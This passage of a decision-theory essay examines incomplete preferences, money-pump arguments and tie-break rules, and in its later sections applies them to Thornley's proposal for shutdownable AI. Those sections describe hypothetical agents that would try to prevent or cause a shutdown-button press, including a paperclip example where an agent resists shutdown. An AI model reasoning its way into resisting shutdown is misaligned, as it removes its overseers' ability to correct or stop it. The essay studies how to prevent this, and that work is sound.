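Peter Hammond wanted to keep both the ordering and independence axioms. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), he required an agent to behave consistently in every part of a decision tree and to accept the same outcomes however the tree is laid out. He proved that an agent meeting these conditions must have a preference ordering that obeys independence.

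The single-souring tree shows why gaps fail his test. When A, B and A− are all on offer at once, A and B are acceptable and A− is not. When only B and A− are on offer, both are acceptable. If the agent is permitted to make the first trade, it may then take A−, which was unacceptable when all three were on offer. If it is not permitted to make that trade, it can't reach B, which was acceptable. Either way, the layout of the tree affects which options the agent may end up with.

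Critics find it odd that the cautious agent declines an otherwise acceptable trade because a later offer rules it out. Hammond's conditions come close to stating this objection formally. But the agent violates those conditions only by forgoing an acceptable alternative, so anyone who doubts that this is a defect has the same reason to doubt that the layout of a decision tree must never matter.

In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, Steele (2010) criticises Hammond's argument and replaces it with one based on sure losses. For those who deny that sure losses matter, she turns to Seidenfeld's argument, which she finds much more persuasive than others had. She thinks the critical issue is how to model an agent's future choices when it is "indifferent" between branches, though she also considers how one might resist Seidenfeld's conclusions.

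The same issue determines what happens in the precaution tree. Under the precautionary rule, every outcome the agent might rationally pick counts as a possible danger. If the agent instead assigns probabilities to its later choices, or knows its own habits, it will often be free to refuse the first offer. One can therefore attribute the payment to how the agent models its future choices rather than to its preferences.

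### How much it matters that such problems are rare

Gustafsson considers rarity irrelevant. He assumes that if preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. His reason is that there is no "rational luck", so whether you are rational can't depend on which situation you happen to face. He doesn't claim that exploitable preferences are likely to have bad effects.

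Rarity does matter if the question is how well an agent will do. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* is about whether artificial agents with gaps can be capable, and it treats avoiding foreseeable losses as relevant. To run the precaution tree, an exploiter would have to know where the agent's gaps are, control all the careers on offer, and convince the agent that each refusal will lead to exactly the next offer. Anyone with that much knowledge and control could probably profit more easily by deception or threats, and complete preferences wouldn't protect against those. Exploitable preferences also needn't be ruinous. Majority voting can give a company's board cyclic preferences even when each director's ranking is consistent, but companies in competitive markets still use it.

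Forgone sure gains are harder to dismiss as rare, because they don't require an exploiter. If you can leave a job but could return to it only on worse terms, your choice has the structure of a single-souring tree. The people offering you the jobs needn't know anything about your preferences or about each other.

How much a cautious agent loses then depends on whether the offers involve different rates of exchange. If it faces the original single-souring tree a hundred times and always keeps A, it still has a preferential gap between that record and one where it sometimes ended with B. If it faces the pair of trees a hundred times, refusing leaves it 20 points worse off under the first weighing and 80 points worse off under the second.

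## Accepting the trade and letting earlier choices settle later ones

A cautious agent refuses the first trade in the single-souring tree because it can't rely on itself to keep B afterwards. The agent could also protect itself by accepting the trade and then keeping B, though critics treat refusal as its only protection. This wouldn't go against any of its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A− to B. The agent only needs something other than its preferences to settle the second choice.

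A plan-respecting tie-break lets an agent's earlier plans or refusals settle a later choice across a preference gap, but never overrides a strict preference. Elliott Thornley, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Sami Petersen have each proposed a way for an agent to choose like this.

### Never taking something worse than what you turned down

Under Thornley's rule, an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it likes less than that option. An agent that trades A for B in the single-souring tree has turned down A. It likes A− less than A, so it won't then trade B for A−, and it ends with B. If it declines the first trade, it ends with A.

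Thornley argues that a rule like this will never conflict with the agent's preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its later choices. Suppose the agent gives up A and then has to choose between X and Y, and it prefers X. The rule could make the agent take Y only by excluding X, which means that the agent prefers A to X. By transitivity, the agent then prefers A to Y as well. An agent with foresight would never have given up A to choose between two worse options.

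A similar argument shows that the agent is safe from temptation. An exploiter who wants to be sure of getting B back must offer something the agent prefers to B. If the agent preferred A to that offer, it would also prefer A to B, which it doesn't. So any offer the agent's preferences compel it to accept is no worse than A.

The job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A can't use the rule so easily. Suppose they hold A, have refused B and are now offered C. The rule excludes C because they like it less than B, but they prefer C to A. Following the rule would keep this candidate from paying to get A back, but only by making them act against a strict preference.

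Thornley's rule applies only after the agent has turned something down, so the agent needs another rule for its first choice. It can use the precautionary rule, as long as it leaves out any options that Thornley's rule excludes when it predicts its later choices. In the single-sweetening tree, an agent that trades A for B can still end up with B or A+, since neither is worse than A. The precautionary rule therefore requires the trade, as it did before.

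The combination makes a bigger difference in the precaution tree, where caution alone requires the agent to pay for A− to avoid its own later mistakes. Once the agent has refused A−, Thornley's rule stops it from accepting A−−, and once it has refused B, the rule stops it from accepting B−. If it refuses the first offer, it can therefore expect to end up only with A or B. It prefers A to A− and doesn't prefer A− to B, so the precautionary rule now forbids paying for A−.

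### Solving the problem once for each later pick

With Rabinowicz's 1995 procedure, the agent works out its later picks together with its first choice. In the single-souring tree, it goes through four steps:

1. It finds the choice that its preferences don't settle, which is the one between B and A−.
2. It splits the problem into two versions. In one version it will keep B, and in the other it will take A−.
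3. It solves each version by backward induction. If it will keep B, it is really choosing between A and B, and may take either. If it will take A−, it is really choosing between A and A−, so it keeps A.
4. It compares the solutions. These end with A or with B, and it may follow either because it prefers neither.

Trading and then taking A− doesn't solve either version. An agent following the precautionary rule treats its later pick as a danger to guard against, while an agent that splits the problem treats it as something it can decide now. In the precaution tree, an agent that splits the problem at every gap finds solutions that end with A, with A− and with B, and discards the one that ends with A− because it prefers A.

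This works if the agent then sticks to its plan, which Rabinowicz expects it to do while it lacks "a positive reason for deviation". But if the agent trades A for B and then chooses afresh between the remaining options, B and A−, it may take A−.

Petersen's Proposition 4, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, is the result that splitting doesn't guarantee opportunism even when the agent combines it with strong maximality.

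*A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) motivates strong maximality with the example of a teacher choosing the best of three students. The teacher ranks Ann above Bob and Bob level with Carol, but can't rank Ann against Carol because their scores overlap in both subjects. Ordinary maximality excludes only options that are worse than some other option, so it would allow the teacher to choose Carol. Strong maximality excludes Carol too, because she is level with Bob, who is worse than Ann. The two rules agree when preferences are transitive, as they are in the love-and-money model.

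Petersen traces the failure to a condition called Set Expansion, and Bradley shows that neither rule has to satisfy it. Set Expansion requires that if two options are both acceptable in a small set, and one remains acceptable when the set grows, the other does too. B and A− are both acceptable when they are the only options, but when A is added, B remains acceptable and A− does not. Backward induction starts at the end of the tree, where A is no longer available, so it treats A− as acceptable.

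### Using the original problem to break ties

Petersen therefore proposes a rule that takes account of the earlier stages of the problem. He calls it Dynamic Strong Maximality. A plan is acceptable at a given point if it meets two conditions:

- Strong maximality allows it in a choice among all the plans still available.
- No other plan that passes this test was acceptable at an earlier point when this one was not.

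In the single-souring tree, the possible outcomes at the start are A, B and A−. A− is unacceptable because A is better. If the agent trades A for B, both B and A− pass the first test, but only B was acceptable at the start, so the agent keeps B.

In the single-sweetening tree, A is unacceptable at the start because A+ is better. The agent must make the first trade and may then keep B or take A+. In the precaution tree, only A and B are acceptable at the start. The agent refuses the first two offers and may then take B at the third or keep A.

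The table adds Peter Hammond's dual-souring tree, in which one branch offers A or B− and the other offers B or A−. The table assumes that an agent following Thornley's rule treats every option on the branch it didn't take as turned down.

| Tree | Precautionary rule alone | Thornley's rule plus precaution | Dynamic Strong Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | A | A or B | A or B |
| Single-sweetening | B or A+ | B or A+ | B or A+ |
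| Precaution | A− | A or B | A or B |
| Dual-souring | A, A−, B or B− | A or B | A or B |

In all four trees, an agent using either tie-break ends with something at least as acceptable as anything else it could have had. It may also accept the first trade in the single-souring tree, which the cautious agent always refuses.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, also handles the decision tree in which an agent that gives up A can see one of two recruiters. The first offers A+ or B, and the second offers A− or B+. A cautious agent could keep A and miss a sure gain. Under Petersen's rule, only A+ and B+ are acceptable at the start, so the agent gives up A and takes either A+, the better accounting job, from the first recruiter or B+, the better music job, from the second.

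The rule's effect on later choices is clearest in the pair of single-souring trees whose goods add up. The cautious agent keeps A in the first and C, eight units of love, in the second, although it prefers the total it would get by trading A for B and C for D, nine units of money. Dynamic Strong Maximality excludes keeping both A and C, but allows three other combinations:

| Combination | Total (love, money) | First weighing | Second weighing |
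|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | (0, 19) | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| B and D | (10, 9) | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| B and C | (18, 0) | 7.2 | 10.8 |

If the agent trades A for B in the first tree, it may end the second with either C or D. If it keeps A, it must end with D. This requirement doesn't go against any preference, because an agent that has kept A still has a gap between adding C and adding D, but its choice in the first tree has settled its choice in the second.

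### What the propositions guarantee

Petersen proves that these results hold generally. Proposition 5 shows that if an agent knows the whole tree, uses backward induction with splitting, and applies Dynamic Strong Maximality, it always reaches an outcome that strong maximality would allow in a single choice among all the tree's outcomes. The agent therefore never ends up with an outcome it likes less than another it could have reached.

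The proof requires only strong acyclicity, which is weaker than transitivity. The job candidate's cyclic preferences violate even this condition, so the result doesn't apply to the candidate.

Proposition 6 extends the result to uncertainty. A plan is acceptable at a later point exactly when it was acceptable at an earlier one, so an agent never has to abandon a plan it rightly adopted. The proposition further assumes that reaching a later point doesn't by itself change how the agent ranks plans. It also assumes that the agent treats a plan as a list of what it would do in each contingency, and values the plan by weighting those contingencies by their probabilities.

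An agent can also use the rule without predicting its own later choices, by picking an acceptable plan at each point and starting on it. For such "naive" agents, Petersen has to also assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Backward induction doesn't require this assumption. Proposition 6 covers versions of Newcomb's problem, in which someone decides how much money to offer the agent by predicting what it will do when it sees the offer.

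Petersen's 2024 talk *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps* summarises the main results, which are that ordinary maximality with backward induction does not ensure consistency over time, but another rule does. Petersen lists a paper called *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

When later offers are uncertain, the agent has to remember its plan. Suppose an agent that trades A for B will later be offered A+ with probability 0.55 and A− otherwise. A precautionary agent that has made this trade may refuse A+ and accept A−, although accepting A+ and refusing A− is better under both weighings. Dynamic Strong Maximality rules out the worse plan at the start. It also rules out keeping A, because trading and then accepting whichever option is offered scores slightly higher under both weighings.

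An agent that plans to accept whatever it is offered will accept A−, and an agent that plans to keep B will refuse A+. Both plans are acceptable. But an agent that only checks whether each choice belongs to some acceptable plan could accept A− and also refuse A+, which is the plan that the rule excluded. Jaffray found the same weakness in agents that commit only to making moves that belong to undominated plans.

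Thornley's rule gives a different result because it compares options rather than plans. An agent that has given up A can never accept A−, so it can't plan to accept whatever it is offered, even though it prefers that plan to keeping A. Thornley defends his rule only for agents that know in advance which trades they will face. When offers are uncertain, Dynamic Strong Maximality is the better rule.

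### Whether the agent can rely on its later self

These guarantees assume that the agent will follow the tie-break when it reaches the later choice. Separability makes this harder to assume, because if the agent has no reason to refuse A− once it holds B, it is not obvious why it should expect to refuse it.

Philosophers have discussed this problem as part of a wider dispute about resolute choice, which McClennen defended. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments.

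| Version | What happens when the agent adopts a plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan even if it prefers not to | Once it prefers to deviate, the plan no longer serves its ends |
| Revision | It comes to prefer following the plan | If it has to change its preferences to escape, the original ones still seem irrational |
| Constraint | It becomes unable to deviate | People can still break their plans after making them |
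| Second-order | It has a higher-level preference for being steadfast | This preference should already be part of its overall preferences |
| Fine-grained | It cares whether it reached an outcome by sticking to the plan | Caring about this for its own sake is irrational |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers not to | Deviating doesn't seem irrational |

The job candidate needs a form of resoluteness strong enough to override or replace their preference for C at the last offer. An agent with preferential gaps needs only the conservative form, which means following its plan when it has no preference between the options.

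Gustafsson also argues that if an agent can start by changing its preferences or restricting its later choices, the decision tree should include this as an option. For Odysseus, sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast was a different option from sailing past them untied. An exploiter could then charge the agent so much for the extra option that it isn't worth taking. The argument doesn't obviously apply to a tie-break, which may just be how the agent settles any choice that its preferences leave open. In that case, the agent needn't do anything extra at the start that the exploiter could charge for.

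Gustafsson accepts that the conservative version never makes an agent act against its preferences, and that it would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it. But he doesn't think rationality requires it. Suppose the agent in the precaution tree plans to keep A and has refused the first three offers. It never preferred this plan to one that ends with B−. Its only reason for not planning to take B− was presumably that it could have B instead. Now that B is gone, that reason no longer applies, and taking B− doesn't seem irrational.

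This is a good argument that the agent has no reason to stick to its plan, but it gives the agent no reason to abandon the plan either. Bradley points out that preferences often explain only why someone didn't choose certain options. Explaining why they chose one of the others takes something else, such as how they saw the choice or which conventions they follow. The agent at the fourth offer has to choose somehow, and a plan seems no less suitable than a coin. If it follows its plan, it won't end with B− after refusing B, as it might if it tossed a coin.

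But the agent can appreciate this advantage only before it refuses B. Gustafsson is right that the advantage gives the agent no reason to keep A at the fourth offer, since the agent doesn't prefer A to B−. A tie-break is worth having for its effect across the whole tree, even though the agent has no reason to follow it at any single choice.

Jaffray thinks the fundamental problem with resolute choice is whether it is psychologically feasible. He contrasts resolute choice with ordinary foresight, which treats the agent's successive selves as players in a game and finds a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no self could do better by departing from its part, so each can expect the others to play theirs. A plan to trade A for B and then keep B meets this test, because the later self doesn't prefer A− to B, but the job candidate's plan to refuse C fails it. Jaffray allows later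 selves a limited obedience to earlier ones, and a tie-break requires about as little obedience as possible.

As Gustafsson notes, an agent can follow the conservative approach without violating separability. Only the claim that rationality requires the approach conflicts with it. A defender of gaps can therefore take either of two positions:

- **Rationality requires the tie-break.** Separability is then false, and Gustafsson's derivation of the precautionary rule fails.
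- **Rationality merely allows the tie-break.** Separability can then be true, and the agent may still follow the tie-break every time and know that it will. But Gustafsson's derivation still makes its first trade irrational.

Rabinowicz may need only the weaker position that it is rational to expect that one will follow a plan. According to Gustafsson, he stresses this point, and it is unclear whether he also thinks breaking the plan would be irrational.

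The weaker position is enough to show that declining the trade isn't the agent's only protection. An agent that reliably keeps B is safe after trading A away, even if taking A− wouldn't be irrational. If Gustafsson's premises still rule out the trade, that counts more against the premises than against the agent. For an agent without that disposition, declining may still be the best policy.

### Whether the agent still has gaps in practice

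A tie-break might also make an agent behave as if it had complete preferences, if the agent always settles its gaps in whatever way avoids a loss. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. It matters for Thornley's proposal about AI, which relies on agents having gaps between outcomes in which people shut them down at different times. If an agent behaves as if it had no such gaps, it may start trying to influence whether anyone presses the shutdown button.

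Petersen replies with an argument, developed with Eric Chen, about what the agent's preferences permit. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water that lies in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to walk either way and its preferences haven't changed. Similarly, an agent that trades A for B in the single-souring tree will predictably refuse A−. This doesn't narrow its options, because A− was never acceptable while A was available.

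In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth objects that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks one of several acceptable plans, and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. When it comes to shutting down an AI, Wentworth cares about what the agent does, not what it was once permitted to do. An agent that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might actively prevent people from pressing it.

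The pair of single-souring trees supports part of this objection. An agent that keeps A must then choose D, as it would if it valued a unit of money more than a unit of love. Someone who saw only these choices could describe it as having a fixed exchange rate. But that description would not reliably predict what the agent would do if it faced the two trees again from the start, since it might then choose B and C.

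Petersen makes a similar point in reply to a reader who asked for a case that complete preferences couldn't represent. Suppose an agent will take either A+ or B when offered A, A+ and B. A complete ranking can represent this if the agent is indifferent between A+ and B and prefers both to A. An agent with that ranking would have to take B+ when offered A+, B and B+, but an agent with a gap between A+ and B+ might take A+, so no complete ranking can represent its choices in both cases.

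Petersen is right that the gaps in the agent's preferences are real and that we need them to predict what it might do in a new problem, though, as Wentworth correctly says, they needn't show in its behavior once it has picked a plan. Petersen agrees that permitting several outcomes isn't enough to make an AI safe to shut down. He thinks gaps are needed so that an agent won't mind a shift in the probabilities of different shutdown times, and he relies on the other conditions in Thornley's proposal to determine how the agent acts.

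Another commenter posed a dilemma for an agent that can reach a better outcome of one kind only by passing through an outcome of another kind, with a gap at each step. In the single-sweetening tree, for example, the agent has to go from A to B before it can reach A+. If the agent refuses because of the gap between A and B, it misses a guaranteed gain. If it accepts, the commenter argued, it behaves like a set of subagents that bargain with each other and so form a larger agent.

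Petersen answered that his rule allows the agent to end with either A+ or B, so neither is mandatory. The commenter correctly replied that the first trade is still mandatory. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality has a gap between A and B, but it always gives up A when A+ is available later. Such an agent will therefore sometimes act to move itself from one kind of outcome to another.

A committee of bargaining subagents, with one member for each weighing, would behave somewhat differently. Starting from A, it would move to B only if it was sure to go on to A+, because the first weighing ranks B below A, so it would always end with A+. Petersen's agent may stop at B, because his rule gives no special weight to the option the agent started with.

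### When the agent discovers new options

Petersen assumes in his argument about permission that the agent has considered the options it will face. Suppose it sees only a choice between A and B, takes B, and then discovers that it can swap B for A−, which it hadn't considered. Petersen extends his rule to such cases by having the agent judge its options against the original tree and the new part together. A is better than A−, so the agent must keep B, even though it has a preferential gap between B and A−.

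Petersen counts this as trammelling. An agent that knew about A− from the start would do exactly the same thing, but he doesn't count that as trammelling. His distinction depends on what the agent knew when it chose B, so his definition is less useful to someone who, like Wentworth, cares mainly about behaviour.

An agent can also miss a gain through ignorance. If it keeps A because it thinks the trade leads only to B, it may later learn that it could have had A+. Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences who is indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake, so incomplete preferences aren't the cause.

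He then limits how far trammelling can go, in trees without chance events:

- If the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes, trammelling never occurs.
- If it discovers new outcomes and its preferences are transitive, its choice stays free among any available options that have gaps with each other, as long as no outcome it could ever face is better than any of them.
- Suppose, in addition, that the agent's outcomes fall into separate classes, so that it can compare any two outcomes in the same class but never two from different classes. There are then at least as many outcomes among which its choice stays free as there are classes.

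The limit based on classes doesn't apply to the agent that weighs love against money, because its outcomes don't form separate classes. The agent has a gap between accounting at ten units of money and B, but a large enough pay cut always closes the gap. For example, it can compare accounting at ten with accounting at six, and it prefers B to accounting at six.

The limit would apply if no salary could settle the choice between accounting and music. Accounting jobs and music jobs would then form two classes, and the agent would always remain free to choose between the best possible job in each. Its past refusals could still settle choices between lesser jobs. An AI that compared outcomes only when they involved the same shutdown time would have a separate class for each time. Petersen's result would then preserve the gaps between the best outcomes for each shutdown time, but not necessarily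 those between worse outcomes, which the AI might face more often.

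## What completing the preferences would gain and cost

A tie-break determines how the agent acts when it has a gap in its preferences, but it leaves the gap in place. The agent could instead remove its gaps by completing its preferences. In the single-souring tree, it would then know whether it would take B or A− at the second choice, so it would not need to take precautions. But it would have to make some trades that the gaps had left it free to refuse.

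### The pizza agreement

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by completing them. In their pizza example, two people both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no joint preference between anchovy and either of the others. One of them must therefore rank anchovy first and the other last. If each can veto a trade, they will refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni.

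Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is for the two to agree, before any offers arrive, to accept some of these trades. Suppose that half the time they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and the other half they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If they veto both trades, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they accept both, they still eat anchovy half the time, but they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half, so both of them gain from the agreement.

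If one offer is more common than the other, they can randomise. Suppose they can swap mushroom for anchovy 30% of the time and anchovy for pepperoni 60% of the time. They can accept every offer of anchovy and toss a coin to decide whether to accept each offer of pepperoni. They then gain an anchovy pizza 30% of the time and give one up equally often, so the chance of anchovy again stays the same.

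This agreement in effect completes their preferences. They now always trade mushroom for anchovy and treat anchovy and pepperoni as equally good. An agent that was indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, and preferred both to mushroom, could behave the same way.

The same method works on some agents in the single-sweetening tree. Suppose an agent trades A for B half the time, and then trades B for A+ half the time. It ends with A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and A+ a quarter of the time. It could instead commit to always making the first trade and then keeping B a quarter of the time. It would end with B as often as before, but with A+ in place of A. Its average score would rise from 5.65 to 5.95 under the first weighing and from 4.6 to 4.8 under the second. The agent would pay a small fee to be able to make this commitment.

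Thornley replies that this works only on an agent that sometimes keeps A. An agent that follows his rule or the precautionary rule never keeps A when it knows A+ is coming, so it can't gain by moving probability from A to A+.

Wentworth and Lorell's pizza eaters keep what they have whenever they lack a preference. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead defines a lack of preference as a disposition to choose at random between the options. He points out that some sets of options have no obvious status quo for an agent to keep.

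### Offers the agent can't foresee

Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades it will be able to make. When someone offers the pizza eaters anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they may not know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. He suspected that small decision trees make gaps look safer than they are, because they implicitly assign zero probability to most possible trades. He also noted that in Thornley's examples, the agent never actively prefers keeping its gaps to completing its preferences.

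A stronger version of this point supports completing preferences in advance. An agent that follows a rule based on past refusals settles its gaps only as it meets them. If chance could present it with a wide variety of trades, it may settle one gap in a way that fits badly with how it settles the next, and so follow a plan that is worse than another by its own preferences.

The love-and-money model shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent faces a long series of choices in random order, and the love and money it gets add up over the series. Half the choices are between A and B, and half are between C (eight units of love) and D (nine units of money). The table gives the average result for one choice of each kind.

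| How the agent chooses | Takes | Average (love, money) | First weighing | Second weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin each time | A or B, C or D | (9, 9.5) | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gives love a weight of 0.45 | A and D | (0, 19) | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| Gives love a weight of 0.51 | B and D | (10, 9) | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Gives love a weight of 0.55 | B and C | (18, 0) | 7.2 | 10.8 |

An agent that tosses coins would do better under both weighings if it instead gave love a weight of 0.51. Each of the other two completions raises one score and lowers the other. The argument from unknown offers therefore shows that some completion is better than settling gaps haphazardly, but not that every completion is.

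Still, all three completions have an advantage over tossing coins, because no other plan is better than any of them under both weighings. The same would be true for any series of separate choices whose goods add up. A plan that scored higher under both of the agent's weighings would also score higher under any weighing between them, so an agent using that weighing would already have chosen it. An agent with a fixed exchange rate therefore doesn't need to forecast its offers or remember what it turned down.

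An agent with complete preferences still needs foresight when one trade leads to another. With a love weight of 0.45, A scores 5.5 and B scores 4.5, so the agent won't trade A for B unless it knows that it can then trade B for A+, which scores 6.05. Otherwise it will miss the gain.

Thornley has several replies to the argument from unknown offers:

- **An agent can plan for offers it isn't sure of.** It can predict what it would do after each possible offer and treat the first trade as a gamble over the results, as in the earlier calculation with an uncertain offer of A+. If it prefers the gamble, it trades. If it has no preference, neither choice is worse than the other.
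- **Ignorance gives the agent no motive to change.** If it knows that a better gamble is available, it won't choose a worse one. If it doesn't know, the missed opportunity can't prompt it to complete its preferences.
- **Bad luck isn't peculiar to gaps.** When chance decides which offers arrive, any agent may end up with less than it would have had if it had chosen differently, even if its preferences are complete.
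- **The argument fits a different situation.** It works best if a designer with foresight is choosing preferences for an agent that will judge each offer on its own. That doesn't show that an agent with foresight would complete its own preferences, and a human designer might have other reasons to want gaps.

Part of the disagreement is about when one gamble is better than another. Some critics rely on Strict Statewise Maximality. Thornley, like Francis and Gustafsson, rejects this principle because it leads to cyclic preferences.

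The rest depends on what the agent knows and when it makes its plan. If it knows before the series begins how common each kind of choice will be, it can plan to always take B and D. If it then breaks ties by following that plan, it gets everything that the best completion would get it.

The agent's position is different if it starts planning only after it knows its situation. The pizza eaters who already hold mushroom, and know that no one will offer them pepperoni, have no joint reason to accept anchovy. Their agreement benefits them when they start with anchovy instead. They therefore need to make it before they learn which pizza they will start with, and stick to it afterwards.

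Thornley's point about ignorance is least convincing when an agent knows that it will face many offers at different rates but doesn't know what those offers will be. It can't work out a detailed plan, but it knows enough to see that a consistent exchange rate would protect it from contradicting itself. One could describe adopting such a rate either as completing its preferences or as making a very general plan, which brings back the dispute about trammelling.

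An AI might also complete its preferences in advance to avoid money pumps. Thornley replies that it could use resolute choice instead. He argues that whether resolute choice is rational matters little to an AI designer, who only needs to know whether training can produce it.

### Completing the running example

Suppose the agent that cares about love and money settles on a weight of 0.45 for love and 0.55 for money. A then scores 5.5, A− scores 4.95, B scores 4.5, A−− scores 4.4 and B− scores 4.05. In the precaution tree, A scores higher than anything on offer, so the agent refuses all four offers and keeps A.

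But suppose the agent starts with B, the music career, and its only offer is A−, accounting at nine units of money. Before completing its preferences, it could accept or refuse. Now it has to accept, because A− scores 4.95 and B scores 4.5. The trade raises its score from 4 to 5.4 on the first weighing and lowers it from 6 to 3.6 on the second.

The agent accepts the larger fall on the second weighing for the smaller rise on the first because a love weight of 0.45 amounts to counting the first three times as heavily. It would give up ten units of love for any accounting career that paid more than about 8.2 units of money.

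This trade is not a loss by the agent's original preferences, which had a gap between B and A−. Someone who defends a cautious agent because it doesn't prefer B to A should therefore accept that this trade is not a loss either. A critic who counts the lost chance of B against caution should also count it against completion. The cautious agent gives up B only when the decision tree makes choosing B dangerous, while the completed agent gives it up whenever accounting pays enough.

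### Choosing one weighing

The completion is also arbitrary. Any weight for love between 0.4 and 0.6 would have made the agent safe in the precaution tree. With a weight of 0.55, it would have ended with B instead of A. Nothing in the agent's original preferences favours either completion.

Splitting the difference does not avoid this, because the result depends on how one states the exchange rate. On the agent's two weighings, a unit of love is worth between two-thirds of a unit of money and one and a half units. The midpoint, about 1.08, makes B worth more than A. A unit of money is likewise worth between two-thirds of a unit of love and one and a half units, but using the midpoint of that range makes A worth more than B. Averaging the weights themselves gives 0.5 for each good, which makes the agent indifferent between the two careers.

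How much the arbitrariness matters depends on why the agent has gaps in its preferences. Thornley distinguishes agents that haven't worked out the correct way to complete their preferences from agents for which there is no correct way. Someone who hasn't thought carefully about two jobs may be the first kind of agent, and can fill the gap by thinking harder. An agent that stores its preferences with limited precision will also have many tiny gaps, and more precision would help it slightly but may not be worth the effort. But if there is no correct exchange rate between love and money, the agent can only pick a rate arbitrarily.

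Gustafsson considers the related objection that completeness would require an agent to form an opinion about every possible pair of options. He replies that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one compared them. A calculator can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum in advance. Similarly, an agent needs only a method for ranking any two options when it compares them.

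A fixed pair of weights is a method of this kind, and it takes very little work to use. Gustafsson's reply therefore deals with the worry that complete preferences would be too much work, but he doesn't say which weights the agent should use. He doesn't need to, because he argues only that a rational agent's preferences are complete, whatever their content. An agent that completes its preferences for safety still has to choose the weights, and they may determine which career it ends up with.

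Making an agent choose also doesn't complete its preferences. To get the benefits of completion, the agent has to settle each gap the same way every time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, discuss a common way of training language models, in which people must say which of two answers they prefer. A person who finds the answers incomparable can't say so, and may choose differently if she sees the same pair again. A system that assumes her preferences are complete will then take her to be less than fully rational. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a system learning from people should allow for gaps in their preferences.

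### Why an AI might need its gaps

Completion has a more serious drawback in AI safety, because some researchers want artificial agents to have incomplete preferences about when people shut them down. They hope that an agent with no preference about the timing will have no reason to interfere with shutdown.

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* explains why this is difficult to achieve with complete preferences. It considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. The first theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent reasons backwards from its later choices, prefers a higher chance of a gamble it likes more to a higher chance of one it likes less, and doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake.

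Under these assumptions and a weak form of independence, the agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

This would do no harm if useful agents had no preference either way, but a further theorem implies that agents with complete preferences will rarely lack one. Thornley calls indifference a "knife edge", because a slight improvement to either option ends it. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down today after making five paperclips and shutting down tomorrow after making eight. It will prefer to stay on if it discovers a way to make a ninth paperclip tomorrow, and to shut down today if it finds a way to make a sixth before then.

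A preference gap doesn't have this problem, because it can remain when one of the options improves. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. If the agent will be shut down tomorrow either way, it can prefer making eight paperclips before then to making seven. But it has a preference gap between any life that ends today and any life that ends tomorrow, however many paperclips it makes in each.

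Thornley needs a further condition to get from these gaps to an agent that allows shutdown. The condition is that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give up anything to change their probabilities. He compares this to a customer in an ice cream shop who gets a flavour by spinning a wheel. If she has no preference between any of the flavours, she won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. An agent that meets this condition won't give up anything to make one shutdown time more likely than another, a property he calls neutrality.

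His example is an agent that wants only to make paperclips and can spend some resources on resisting shutdown:

| Action | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that ranks every trajectory by its number of paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each shutdown time. It allows shutdown, because that yields 1 paperclip instead of 0 if shutdown comes early, and 3 instead of 2 if it comes late. If it then completed its preferences by ranking all trajectories by number of paperclips, it would start to resist.

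Despite this, Thornley expects such agents to have complete preferences over the choices they actually face. A competent agent never rules out any shutdown time, so its real options are all gambles that give some probability to each of the same times. With some extra conditions, a neutral agent can rank any two such gambles. It lacks preferences between outcomes with definite, different shutdown times, and it faces those choices in training. Later, these gaps make it ignore how likely each shutdown time is.

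An AI like this would therefore seldom be in the same position as the agent in the single-souring tree, but it could still be vulnerable to other money pumps because, as Thornley acknowledges, its preferences violate independence. Suppose X and Y both give one unit of value if shutdown comes early, but X gives six and Y gives five if it comes late. The agent prefers X. Now suppose each option is mixed with an even chance of instead getting one unit and a certain late shutdown. In his example, Y leads to late shutdown much more often than X, so the average value of a late shutdown is now about 2.8 with Y and 1.8 with X, and the agent prefers the mixture with Y.

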